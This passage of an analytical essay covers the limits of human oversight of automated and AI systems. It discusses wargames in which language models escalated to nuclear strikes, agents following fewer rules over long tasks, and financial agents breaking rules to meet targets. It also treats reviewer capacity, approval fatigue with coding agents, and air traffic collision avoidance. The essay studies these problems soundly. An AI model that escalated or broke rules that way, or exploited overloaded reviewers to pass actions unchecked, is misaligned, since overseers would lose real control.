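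The results also don't isolate the effect of the final turn, because the games with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the players were told that whoever struck first would probably survive and that hesitation meant annihilation. In another, they were told that all options had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with deadlines, but twice it came by turn 5 of 15. Those two cases look more like a response to the story about striking first than to an approaching last turn.

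Payne suggests that OpenAI's safety training made GPT-5.2 reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out. He had no access to the training, so he cannot confirm this. Whatever the cause, testers who had seen only the open-ended games would have badly misjudged the model.

### How far to trust the simulations

With so few games, some of the differences could be luck. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, a split as uneven as winning none of four and six of the other eight would occur about 6% of the time. By the same kind of calculation, a difference as large as the one in its move to nuclear weapons would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

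The rules also encouraged escalation, because a model gained territory by choosing a higher action than its opponent. Simulated accidents could replace a nuclear-level action with one up to three steps higher, but never with a lower one. A critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counted 46 of these accidents and pointed out that they caused two of the three all-out wars. In both cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action. The critic also noted that even the most aggressive model chose the tactical nuclear level or above in at most 11% of its actions. This is compatible with the 95% figure, because one such action in a long game is enough for the game to count.

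League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran their own crisis games at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. The models described their moves freely instead of picking from a list, and at first had no set goals. They found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear war followed only when the researchers told that side to settle a border dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran too few games to say whether the goal, the free choice of moves or the models explain the difference from Payne's results. I think the goal is probably part of the answer, since the financial agents also broke rules when they had only a target to meet.

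Newer models have since replaced all three models that Payne tested. His results are good evidence that one model's restraint depended heavily on the situation, but they don't show how often a current model would recommend a nuclear strike.

### How machine failures differ from human ones

The Apollo computer handled the fifth alarm the same way it had handled the first. By then, a person might have been rattled or have stopped paying attention to alarms. Language-model agents are less consistent than the Apollo computer. In a preliminary test, Jiang and Tang found that agents followed fewer rules when a task ran beyond fifty steps or when their tools kept producing errors. Whatever the cause, a supervisor would have to watch the agents more closely as the task went on.

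Machines can also produce something like fixation without any fear. In Napoleonic wargames run by League and Dawson, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened earlier in the game. The model was apparently repeating history instead of responding to the situation. This failure is easier to confirm in a machine than in a ship's crew, because a tester can change one fact in a simulation and run it a thousand times.

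When designers leave something out, the machine repeats the resulting mistake quickly. Suppose a rule gives the wrong answer in one case out of a thousand. A person who handles one case a minute reaches such a case about every 17 hours, and may notice that something looks odd. A program that handles one case a second makes the mistake three or four times an hour until a person notices.

Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. If two people each miss 5% of dangerous cases, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one dangerous case in 400. If two copies of a model each miss 5%, and they miss the same cases, both will miss one in 20, so the second copy adds no protection. In practice, copies can give different answers because their writing usually involves some randomness. But League and Dawson point out that every copy has the same biases, so running the model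 again gives a more precise answer but not a more accurate one.

People who share training and information also make mistakes together, as when several of the Vincennes crew came to believe that the airliner was descending. But a rival model or a person with different training is more likely than another copy to catch a model's error. Having identical copies does make repairs easier, because developers who find a flaw can correct it in all of them, but a faulty correction also reaches every copy.

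## How many judgements a minute people can make

If a machine repeats its mistakes until a person notices, somebody has to check its work, and people can check only a limited amount in a given time. *Judgement capacity* is the number of decisions a person or team can make per minute at a stated quality. Suppose a monitoring program sends a team 120 alerts an hour, and each takes one person 90 seconds to decide properly. The judgement rate is then two a minute, but one person's judgement capacity is only 40 an hour, or two every three minutes.

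Each hour therefore brings three hours of work. Three people could do it only if they never paused and each alert arrived just as someone became free. *Utilisation* is the share of the decision-makers' time that incoming decisions take up:

utilisation = (decisions per hour × hours per decision) / number of people

Three people would be busy 100% of the time, four 75% and five 60%. Keeping that share at or below 70% takes at least 3/0.7, or about 4.3, people, so in practice five.

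The 70% figure comes from research on people who supervise automated systems. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several earlier studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy for more than 70% of the time. But they call utilisation a crude measure, because it doesn't distinguish between kinds of work, such as routine confirmations and hard choices.

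### Why waits grow so quickly

One reason to leave slack is that alerts arrive irregularly. The simplest result in queueing theory gives the average time an alert waits before anyone starts on it, where *u* is the utilisation:

mean wait = time per decision × *u*/(1 − *u*)

The table applies this to one person who takes 90 seconds per alert on average.

| Utilisation | Mean wait, in decision times | Mean wait | Alerts that wait over 10 minutes |
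|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1.5 minutes | 2% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 3.5 minutes | 9% |
| 80% | 4 | 6 minutes | 21% |
| 95% | 19 | 28.5 minutes | 68% |
| 100% | No limit | No limit | Nearly all, eventually |

At 80% utilisation, alerts wait an average of six minutes. If an alert is useless after ten minutes, one in five expires before anyone looks at it.

Waits grow this fast because a busy person has little spare time to clear a backlog. Suppose a person can handle 40 alerts an hour and a burst leaves ten extra in the queue. At 50% utilisation, 20 new alerts arrive each hour, so the person clears the backlog in half an hour. At 95%, 38 arrive each hour, and clearing it takes five hours.

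The formula assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, that one person handles them in order, and that most decisions are short but a few are very long. If every decision took exactly 90 seconds, the average wait would be half as long. Real alerts often come in clusters because one fault can set off many, and this clustering makes waits longer.

Alerts wait much less time when people share a queue. If five people take the 120 alerts from a single queue, the average wait is about 11 seconds. If each of the five has a separate queue, the average wait is 135 seconds, because some people sit idle while others have alerts piling up. With four people sharing a queue, it is about 46 seconds.

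### People hurry

The formula also assumes that people spend the same time on each decision however long the queue is, which is usually wrong. If two people receive 120 alerts an hour and can decide only 80 properly, the formula predicts that the backlog will grow by 40 an hour. In practice, they could cut each decision to 60 seconds and just keep up. If they cut it to 42 seconds, their utilisation falls to 70% and the queue almost disappears.

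Unless the two people have found a better method, they are making more errors, and a manager who looked only at waiting times would wrongly think the team had plenty of capacity. A short queue may mean that the team is large enough or that it has stopped checking properly, so a figure for judgement capacity means little unless the quality of the judgements is also stated.

Too little work can also be a problem. Cummings and Mitchell note that operators lose track of a situation when they are bored or complacent, as well as when they are overloaded. So halving the number of alerts might not halve the number that people miss.

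### How many machines one person can supervise

When one person supervises several robots or drones, the judgement rate depends on how often the machines need help. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a formula in 2003 for the number one person can handle, which they called *fan-out*:

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

*Neglect time* is how long a machine keeps working acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long a person needs to get it working again. If a drone can fly alone for five minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one operator can handle six drones, a fan-out of six, by helping one while the other five fly. The operator is then constantly busy, and drones have to wait unless they need help one at a time.

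In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood tested a closely related formula in 2004. Groups of eight people raced for prize money to find ten targets in simulated mazes, with 18 robots available to each player. The researchers measured fan-out as the average number of robots moving at once. With robots that stopped at the first obstacle, players kept 1.5 moving. They managed 2.9 with robots that could bounce off obstacles and 5.1 with robots that could plan a route around them. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the figure for the planning robots rose to 9.1.

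The number therefore depends at least as much on the machine, the task and the display as on the person. Fan-out for the planning robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0 on a smaller screen that forced players to scroll. When the simplest robots moved at three times their slowest speed, players could not keep even one moving all the time.

Olsen and Wood could not observe interaction time directly because much of it is spent thinking. They calculated it from the formula instead, then checked that it stayed about the same for different robots with the same controls. It mostly did, except when fan-out was very low. They had also tried measuring neglect time by leaving robots alone until they got stuck, but this gave figures that were too high. Real users stepped in earlier because they saw a dead end coming or did not trust the robot.

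Cummings and Mitchell argued that the original formula leaves out waiting. A drone may wait because the operator is helping another one, or because the operator has not noticed that it needs help. They added this time to the interaction time:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each drone in the example waits one minute, the limit falls from six to 3.5, so the operator can manage three. In a simulation, people supervised four drones on a mission to destroy air-defence targets. Including waits reduced the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mainly because operators did not notice problems. Even when the drones were so automated that operators stepped in only for exceptions, predicted capacity fell by 36%, so a person on the loop can still limit how many drones the system can handle.

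Newer estimates still disagree, partly because they measure different jobs. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports that earlier estimates ranged from two to 12 vehicles per person, and that most studies had mixed watching with intervening. Its researchers had 24 people watch between three and nine simulated self-driving vehicles without taking control. Stewart Birrell of Coventry University concluded that five vehicles kept operations efficient without overwhelming the supervisor. Someone who also had to take control would presumably manage fewer.

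Julie Adams, who studies people commanding robot swarms, told IEEE Spectrum that the size of the swarm may matter less than researchers had thought. Commanders were most often overloaded when they had to devise several new tactics or check which vehicles were available to launch. The number of machines may therefore not be the best measure of workload, because a swarm that follows one order needs only one judgement, whatever its size.

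Average utilisation can also make a plan look safer than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates that ten robots learning new tasks would take up 8.5% to 30.8% of one shared operator's time, depending on the task. By the 70% standard, one person could supervise 22 robots even on the most demanding task. But the researchers tested only one robot at a time, and they point out that the averages do not limit how many alerts might arrive at once.

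### What a real approval needs

A supervisor who has to approve every action can keep up with almost any rate by approving everything. That is nominal approval. A real approval has to meet four conditions:

- **Time.** The reviewer has long enough to find a fault and work out what should happen instead, which takes longer than reading the proposal.
- **Information.** The reviewer can see facts that would show the proposal to be wrong, preferably from a source other than the machine that made it.
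- **Authority.** The reviewer can refuse without being punished for the delay, and a refusal actually stops the action.
- **Refusals that follow errors.** The reviewer turns down wrong proposals much more often than right ones.

An organisation can promise reviewers time, information and authority in a written procedure, but it has to measure refusals to find out whether they use them. The overall refusal rate is not enough to tell careful reviewing from random refusals. Suppose 1% of a machine's proposals are wrong, and a careful reviewer refuses 80% of those and, by mistake, 1% of the right ones. That reviewer approves about 98% of all proposals, almost the same share as someone who refuses 2% at random.

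Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, likewise argue that people who accept all the advice of a highly accurate AI system score well but add nothing. Researchers therefore have to count separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice. The review found 22 studies since 2018 that measured this properly, and 20 of them used novices. The studies also tested ways to make people rely on AI more appropriately. Seven reported an improvement, five reported harm and six found no clear effect.

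### Time pressure and reliance on AI

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it. The evidence is mixed on whether people do this more when they are in a hurry.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. They first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had a ten-second countdown for half the images.

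The researchers scored reliance from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate). Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it. This increase is small and would move a specialist's final answer from 29.6% to 30.8% if their own estimate was 20% and the AI's was 40%.

Relying more on the AI under the countdown was fairly sensible, since hurrying made the specialists' own estimates worse. Working alone, they were off by an average of 13.6 percentage points without the countdown and 15.3 with it. With the AI's help, they were off by 11.7 points without the countdown and 12.2 with it.

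The AI made the estimates more accurate on average, but it also caused some new errors. Laboratories may need to know whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of a sample, because some genetic tests are unreliable below that level. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, a specialist moved from the right side of this threshold to the wrong side after seeing a wrong AI estimate. The AI corrected a specialist who was on the wrong side in only 29 cases.

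Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, with 19 in 280 estimates under each condition. After a reversal, final estimates were off by an average of 27.8 points under the countdown and 19.4 in the other condition, but with only 19 cases in each, this difference could easily be chance. The countdown was also unlike the pressure in a real laboratory, which usually comes from a pile of waiting samples.

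Other experiments have had conflicting results. Rosbach and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Rice and colleagues, which found that people relied more on automation under time pressure, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, which found that they relied on it less. One possible explanation is that advice also takes time to read and compare with one's own view, so someone in a great hurry may ignore it. Whether time pressure increases automation bias probably depends on whether following the machine is quicker than deciding alone.

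### Code review at three times the volume

Programmers now face the rate problem every day. A developer who wants to change a shared program submits a *pull request*, which a colleague normally reviews before the change becomes part of the program. AI has made these changes much quicker to write but not much quicker to understand.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told them to double their output with AI, and by April 2026 they had.

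| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2 times as many |
| Share reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Share reviewed by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

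The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. This pattern would be expected if people could review only a fixed number carefully and approved the rest with little scrutiny. On these figures, the total number of pull requests with human comments still rose by about two thirds, roughly as much as the number of reviewers.

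Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received a human comment took at least 63 hours from first draft to completion. That figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company kept up by sending a smaller share of its code through careful review.

However, a reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read the code carefully and found nothing wrong. Reviewers also gave AI-written changes some scrutiny. When He and colleagues compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to review. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but it doesn't rule out flaws that take years to cause trouble.

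Open-source projects show a similar but less even pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. The same group's rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI cannot explain all of the shortfall.

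Reviewers also use AI to keep up. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved attention. This may let them review more changes, but it also makes the information they rely on less reliable. If the same model writes a change and explains it, the explanation may repeat a mistake in the change.

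### Approving what an AI agent does

Coding agents can ask for permission many times in an hour. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approved 97% of requests to run a command or take a similar action, but rejected 39% of the plans it presented for approval.

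The approval rate alone could mean that nearly all the commands were harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% of testers refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

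An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught six of the 116 it missed, so adding human approval to the automatic check would have raised the share blocked in this experiment to only 89.6%.

These figures favour the automatic mode that Anthropic was making its default, and Anthropic designed the study. The testers worked in a test environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file were destroyed, so people guarding their own work might be more careful. Still, the decline during the session is large enough to take seriously, and it is hard to explain if the testers were reading every command.

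Many users had already found other ways to reduce the number of requests. In June 2026, about half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let it run certain commands without asking. Almost all of these rules permitted practically any code. They are a form of pre-authorisation, but users probably didn't spend months deliberating over them.

The difference between plans and single commands suggests that people's limited capacity for judgement is better used on plans. A plan arrives less often, covers many actions and concerns something the user understands and cares about. Some of those rejections were surely about taste rather than safety, but they show that people refuse things when they have a reason to look.

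### How to tell when review has become empty

Empty review resembles the breakdowns of judgement aboard Vincennes because in both cases the response no longer depends on the facts. The same test therefore applies, and it is easier to run because reviews are so frequent. An organisation can change one decisive fact in a proposal, send it through the normal queue and see whether the reviewer's answer changes. It has to make sure the test case does no harm if approved, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that testers saw.

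If reviewers approve altered proposals about as often as sound ones, their review does not detect errors, at least of that kind. It takes a fair number of tests to establish this. A reviewer who misses all of 20 planted errors might just have been unlucky, and could still catch as many as 14% of such errors in the long run. After 60 misses in a row, the plausible maximum is about 5%. Reviewers who know that tests are coming may also pay more attention than usual, so the tests could overstate how many errors they normally catch.

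Ordinary records can show where to test first. It is a bad sign if people approve long proposals as quickly as short ones, or faster than anyone could read them. It is also a bad sign if they refuse a smaller share of proposals whenever the queue grows, although the proposals are no better. Reviewers who cannot explain soon afterwards what they approved probably did not examine it. These signs apply to an officer approving airstrikes as much as to a programmer approving code.

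## Air traffic control: limiting the load and automating the last minute

Air traffic control keeps controllers' decisions manageable mainly by limiting how many aircraft reach each controller at once. In the last half-minute before a possible collision, a controller would be too slow, so equipment on board tells the pilots what to do. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions involving jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours, or roughly one every nine years at today's traffic levels. Since 1970 the rate has fallen nearly a hundredfold, while flying hours have risen eightfold.

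| Time before the aircraft would meet | Who or what acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2.5 hours | Traffic managers | Delay or reroute flights |
| Several minutes | Controller | Changes an aircraft's height, course or speed |
| Up to about 2 minutes | Conflict alert | Warns the controller |
| 20–48 seconds | Traffic advisory on board | Tells the pilots to look out |
| 15–35 seconds | Resolution advisory on board | Tells the pilots to climb or descend |

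### How many aircraft one team can handle

Aviation authorities divide the sky into *sectors*, each with its own radio frequency and its own controller or small team. The rules on spacing would allow far more aircraft into most sectors than the team could manage, so a sector is full when the team runs out of time. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, estimate when that happens by adding up four kinds of work:

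- Background work, such as checking the weather forecast, takes 10% of the team's time regardless of traffic.
- Handovers take 15 seconds for each aircraft that passes through.
- Monitoring takes 2 seconds per aircraft every five minutes.
- Conflicts take 50 seconds for each pair of aircraft on course to pass too close.

The table applies their formula to a sector of 10,000 cubic nautical miles, a common size, which aircraft take 20 minutes to cross.

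| Aircraft in the sector | Background | Handovers | Monitoring | Conflicts | Share of time busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10% | 10% | 5% | 10% | 35% |
| 12 | 10% | 15% | 8% | 22% | 55% |
| 16 | 10% | 20% | 11% | 38% | 79% |
| 20 | 10% | 25% | 13% | 59% | 107% |

Conflicts depend on the number of pairs of aircraft, so they grow roughly with the square of the traffic. Going from 8 aircraft to 16 doubles the handovers but nearly quadruples the work on conflicts. Welch and colleagues set the limit at 80%, the load at which controllers in earlier simulations had called a sector full, so this sector can take 16 aircraft. Real American sectors of this size peak at about the same number. But the researchers adjusted some of the task times to fit real traffic counts, so this match is not independent evidence.

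EUROCONTROL, which coordinates air traffic across Europe, sets a lower limit. According to Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, a sector reaches capacity when simulated controllers spend 70% of their time, or 42 minutes in an hour, on recorded tasks. The other 18 minutes include some slack but also cover work that the simulation does not record, such as generally watching the radar screen.

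All these figures depend on how long each task takes, and thinking is the hardest part to time. Transportation Research Board's *Task Load Model* (2010) reviews a model that the research organisation MITRE built for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States. The model allows 27.6 seconds for keeping two aircraft apart, including more than 20 seconds for speaking to the pilot and listening to the reply, but only 1.3 seconds for choosing each turn. The reviewers criticised the developers for never examining in depth what the model lost by leaving out time for perception and thought. Welch and colleagues allow 50 seconds for a conflict, nearly twice as long, though their figure covers more steps.

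The FAA long used a simpler rule. In its *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014), the alert level for a sector depends only on how long aircraft take to cross it: 5 aircraft for a three-minute crossing, 10 for six minutes, and 18 for eleven minutes or more. In *Sector Workload Model for Benefits Analysis and Convective Weather Capacity Prediction*, Welch, Cho and colleagues (2013) calculated that this amounts to 36 seconds of handover work per aircraft, or 100 aircraft an hour. The rule overestimated the capacity of both small busy sectors and large ones because it left out conflicts, which take up most of the work in the former, and monitoring, which takes up most of it in the latter.

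FAA's *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (2018) replaced the rule with a workload model. The resulting number triggers a review but does not automatically close the sector. Under the current order, FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, managers should preferably look 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead and may adjust the number for storms or broken equipment.

Models still need checking against experience. In Senger's *The Luxembourg high*, a controller at EUROCONTROL's centre in Maastricht describes how the centre opened a new sector in April 2013. For the first days, managers allowed only 75% of the planned traffic, or 45 aircraft an hour and at most nine at once. After a week of favourable feedback, they raised the limits to 55 an hour and 14 at once. Controllers later became worried about how the sector handled flights into Paris, a problem the first week's feedback had not revealed, and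 the centre stopped using the sector while it investigated. Sperandio's work suggests that controllers can also hide a rising load by switching to simpler methods.

### Splitting sectors and holding flights back

When a sector is too busy, managers can split it between two teams. Suppose 20 aircraft are due in the sector above, which would give one team a load of 107%. If managers cut the sector across the direction of flight, the same formula gives each team a load of about 73%, rather than half the original load (54%), because every aircraft passes through both halves and needs two handovers. Cutting it lengthways instead gives each team a load of about 60%. This is one reason many sectors are long and narrow.

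Splitting sectors also stops working when they become too small. According to Welch and colleagues' later paper, a sector of 5,000 cubic nautical miles can handle about 120 aircraft an hour, but one of 2,000 can handle only about 50, because conflicts take up too much of the team's time.

If there is no spare team, managers have to reduce the traffic. They can send flights around the sector or, as Senger describes, keep selected short flights below it. They can also delay departures so that aircraft wait at the gate instead of circling in a holding pattern. At the gate, an aircraft burns little or no fuel, and controllers don't have to keep it separated from others.

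These safety limits delay passengers and airlines. EUROCONTROL's *Performance Review Report 2024* puts delays from air traffic management in Europe at 2.13 minutes per flight, the worst level for decades, and their cost to airspace users at about €2.8 billion. The delays explain much of the interest in automation, since the airspace has room for more aircraft than controllers have time to handle.

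### The last minute: TCAS

If two aircraft still get too close, a computer on the ground detects this from their radar tracks and sounds a *conflict alert*, typically with up to two minutes' warning. The on-board *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (TCAS) warns the pilots without going through the controller. The United States required it on large aircraft after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986.

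TCAS works as follows:

1. It sends radio signals to nearby aircraft, whose transponders (automatic radio responders) reply with their height. The delay in the reply gives the distance.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach.
3. If that time is short and the heights are close, it gives a *traffic advisory*, and a voice says "Traffic, traffic". The pilots look for the other aircraft and get ready to act.
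4. If the danger continues, it gives a *resolution advisory*, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.
5. It keeps recalculating, and can strengthen, weaken or reverse the advisory until the aircraft are clear.

EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025) gives the usual timing as 20–48 seconds before closest approach for a traffic advisory and 15–35 seconds for a resolution advisory. TCAS also reacts to short distances, because time alone would trigger the warning too late for aircraft that drift together slowly. At a closing speed of 20 knots, a 35-second warning would come only when the aircraft were 0.2 nautical miles apart.

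To choose a resolution advisory, TCAS first compares a standard climb with a standard descent and picks the direction that leaves the larger gap. It then picks the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that leaves enough room, which the FAA gives as 300 to 700 feet depending on the situation. The calculation allows the pilot five seconds to react. With 25 seconds left, that leaves 20 seconds for the manoeuvre, in which a descent at 1,500 feet a minute moves the aircraft nearly 500 feet. If the pilot took 15 seconds to react, the aircraft would move less than 250 feet.

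When both aircraft have TCAS, they must not both climb or both descend. The one whose transponder has the lower identification number selects its direction first. If it selects a climb, it sends the other a "do not climb" message, and the other selects a suitable descent. Katz and colleagues cite estimates that TCAS cuts the risk of collision about 8-fold if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold if both have it and both crews follow its instructions.

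Unnecessary advisories are the main drawback. EUROCONTROL reports that most resolution advisories come within the last 2,000 feet before an aircraft levels off. An airliner climbing fast towards 33,000 feet may hit another at 34,000 if it keeps climbing, and TCAS has no information that the autopilot is about to level it off.

### ACAS X: a table of costs

TCAS consists of many hand-written rules, and engineers who change one to prevent false alarms may cause problems in situations they did not consider. Its successor, ACAS X, looks up its advisories in a table. For each situation, the table gives the expected penalty for every possible advisory and for issuing none, and the system picks the option with the lowest penalty.

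The designers give a large penalty to a collision and small ones to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory, and estimate how pilots and aircraft are likely to behave. A computer then works backwards from the moment of closest approach, calculating the total penalty for each choice from those it has already found for later moments.

Suppose the system assigns a cost of 10,000 to a collision and 100 to an advisory (all the numbers in this example are invented). An advisory to climb now would leave a 0.01% chance of collision, for an expected cost of 100 + 1 = 101. If the system waits a second, there is a 90% chance that the other aircraft will turn away, at no cost. Otherwise the system will have to issue a later advisory, which would leave a 0.5% chance of collision, for an expected cost of 100 + 50 = 150. The expected cost of waiting is therefore 10% of 150, or 15, which is less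 than 101, so the system waits.

If the designers raise the penalty for a collision to a million, the advisory carries a penalty of 200 and waiting carries one of 510, so the system issues the advisory to climb. ACAS X is a form of pre-authorisation because people decide during the design how many false alarms to accept to prevent one collision.

To keep the table for climbs and descents manageable, the designers used only five quantities: the difference in height, the vertical speeds of the two aircraft, the previous advisory, and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. Because sensors are imprecise, ACAS X looks up several possible situations and weights them by likelihood.

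When two aircraft are at almost the same height, the table sometimes recommends waiting until it is clearer which will end up above the other. It may also recommend nothing just before a collision that neither a climb nor a descent could prevent.

*Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*, issued by the United Nations' aviation agency, ICAO, brought ACAS X into international standards from November 2022. European Union rules (2025) require larger turbine-powered aeroplanes to carry either the latest version of TCAS or ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airliners.

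On most airliners a pilot still flies the advisory by hand. In 2009 Airbus introduced a system, first on the A380, that lets the autopilot fly the advisory while the pilots watch and can take over. This puts the pilots on the loop and removes most of the delay in reacting.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Russian Tupolev carrying 69 people, many of them children, and a Boeing cargo jet with a crew of two were on a collision course at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Both aircraft had the collision-avoidance system TCAS. The German accident investigators' 2004 report reconstructed the last 50 seconds before the collision.

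| Time (UTC) | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS: "Traffic" | TCAS: "Traffic" | |
| 21:34:49 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "Climb", but the crew starts to descend | TCAS: "Descend", and the crew obeys | |
| 21:35:03 | Still descending | Descending | Repeats the instruction |
| 21:35:10 | Still descending | TCAS: "Increase descent" | |
| 21:35:24 | TCAS: "Increase climb" | Descending | |
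| 21:35:32 | Collision | Collision | |

All 71 people died. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and the commander replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew followed the controller. This was consistent with the aircraft's operations manual, which described correctly following the controller's instructions as one of the most important protections against collision, and TCAS as an additional aid.

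The Zurich controller was working alone at two workstations with separate screens and radio frequencies, because a colleague had gone to rest. Managers had tolerated this practice at night for years. He was also guiding a delayed Airbus into Friedrichshafen. Technicians were working on the main radar system, so the visual conflict alert was unavailable, and nobody noticed the audible one. The main telephone line was off too, and the backup was faulty. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision but could not get through.

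Traffic that night was light, so the controller's average workload would have looked safe. He was overloaded for a few minutes because he had to handle two tasks at two screens, and the usual protections were missing. Once the Tupolev's crew acknowledged his instruction, he thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. He did not know what instructions either crew had received from TCAS.

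The investigators blamed the late instruction and the Tupolev's descent against its advisory, but they also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Two Japanese airliners had nearly collided in a similar way in January 2001. In November 2003, ICAO explicitly required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if a controller told them otherwise.

EUROCONTROL's guide now tells pilots to obey an advisory unless doing so would endanger the aircraft, and tells controllers who learn of one not to change the flight path of either aircraft. The machine gets priority because it updates every second and has coordinated with the other aircraft, while the controller may not know that an advisory exists. The rule also means the crew doesn't have to choose between the advisory and the controller's instruction with half a minute left.

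Pilots still sometimes disobey TCAS advisories, often because they think they can see the other aircraft, and EUROCONTROL warns that this can be more dangerous than having no equipment. Engineers also had to make TCAS handle disobedience better. *TCAS II version 7.1* describes how the previous version could fail to reverse an advisory if one crew followed a controller's instructions instead and the two aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically.

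### Washington, 29 January 2025

An Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. One controller was handling both the helicopters and the aircraft using the runways, jobs the tower could split between two people. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was dealing with twelve aircraft.

In January 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded that the high workload of the combined positions had degraded the tower team's performance. The team lost track of the situation, put tasks in the wrong order and did not warn the crews properly. The tower also had no procedure for assessing such risks as they built up.

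But the NTSB gave less weight to workload than to the FAA's placing of a helicopter route so close to the path of landing aircraft, and to the system's reliance on *visual separation*. Under this procedure, a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft takes over responsibility for avoiding it. This reduces the controller's work, but it relies on the judgement of a pilot who may have the wrong aircraft in sight, especially at night. The helicopter's crew said they could see the jet and then failed to avoid it.

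The automatic protections did not prevent the collision. A conflict alert sounded in the tower, and the jet's pilots got a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before impact. They got no resolution advisory because the aircraft were at about 300 feet, and TCAS does not issue one below about 1,000 feet, where an order to descend could be fatal. Safety in that airspace therefore depended on keeping the routes apart and the controller's load low, since no automatic system would tell the pilots how to avoid a collision at the last moment.

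### Managing only the exceptions

In the 1990s, planners proposed a system called *free flight*, in which pilots would choose their own routes and keep a safe distance from other aircraft. Controllers would step in only when something went wrong. Dekker and Woods tested this "management by exception" in an experiment published in 1999 as *To Intervene or not to Intervene*.

Four controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher gathered around a drawing of a future radar screen, with rulebooks for the new system. In the exercise, an aircraft lost its radio, and probably its height reporting and collision-avoidance equipment, while two streams of traffic were crossing. Its pilot had just reported starting a climb. Nobody knew how high the aircraft was, or whether it would go home or to the nearest airport.

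One controller proposed taking charge of all the incoming aircraft, but another said that would be "a mad scramble". Asking every pilot to announce each manoeuvre would flood the radio. Taking charge of only the nearest aircraft might steer them into others still choosing their own paths. A general warning would be little use, because no one could say what the silent aircraft would do. One controller finally asked whether they had to do anything, and the group never agreed on a plan.

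For the controllers, deciding when to step in also meant deciding how. Early on, they could not tell which aircraft were in danger, so they would have had to restrict many of them with little justification. Later, they would have known which ones to move but had little time to move them. Dekker and Woods point out that an alarm does not remove this dilemma, because somebody still has to decide whether it should go off early or late.

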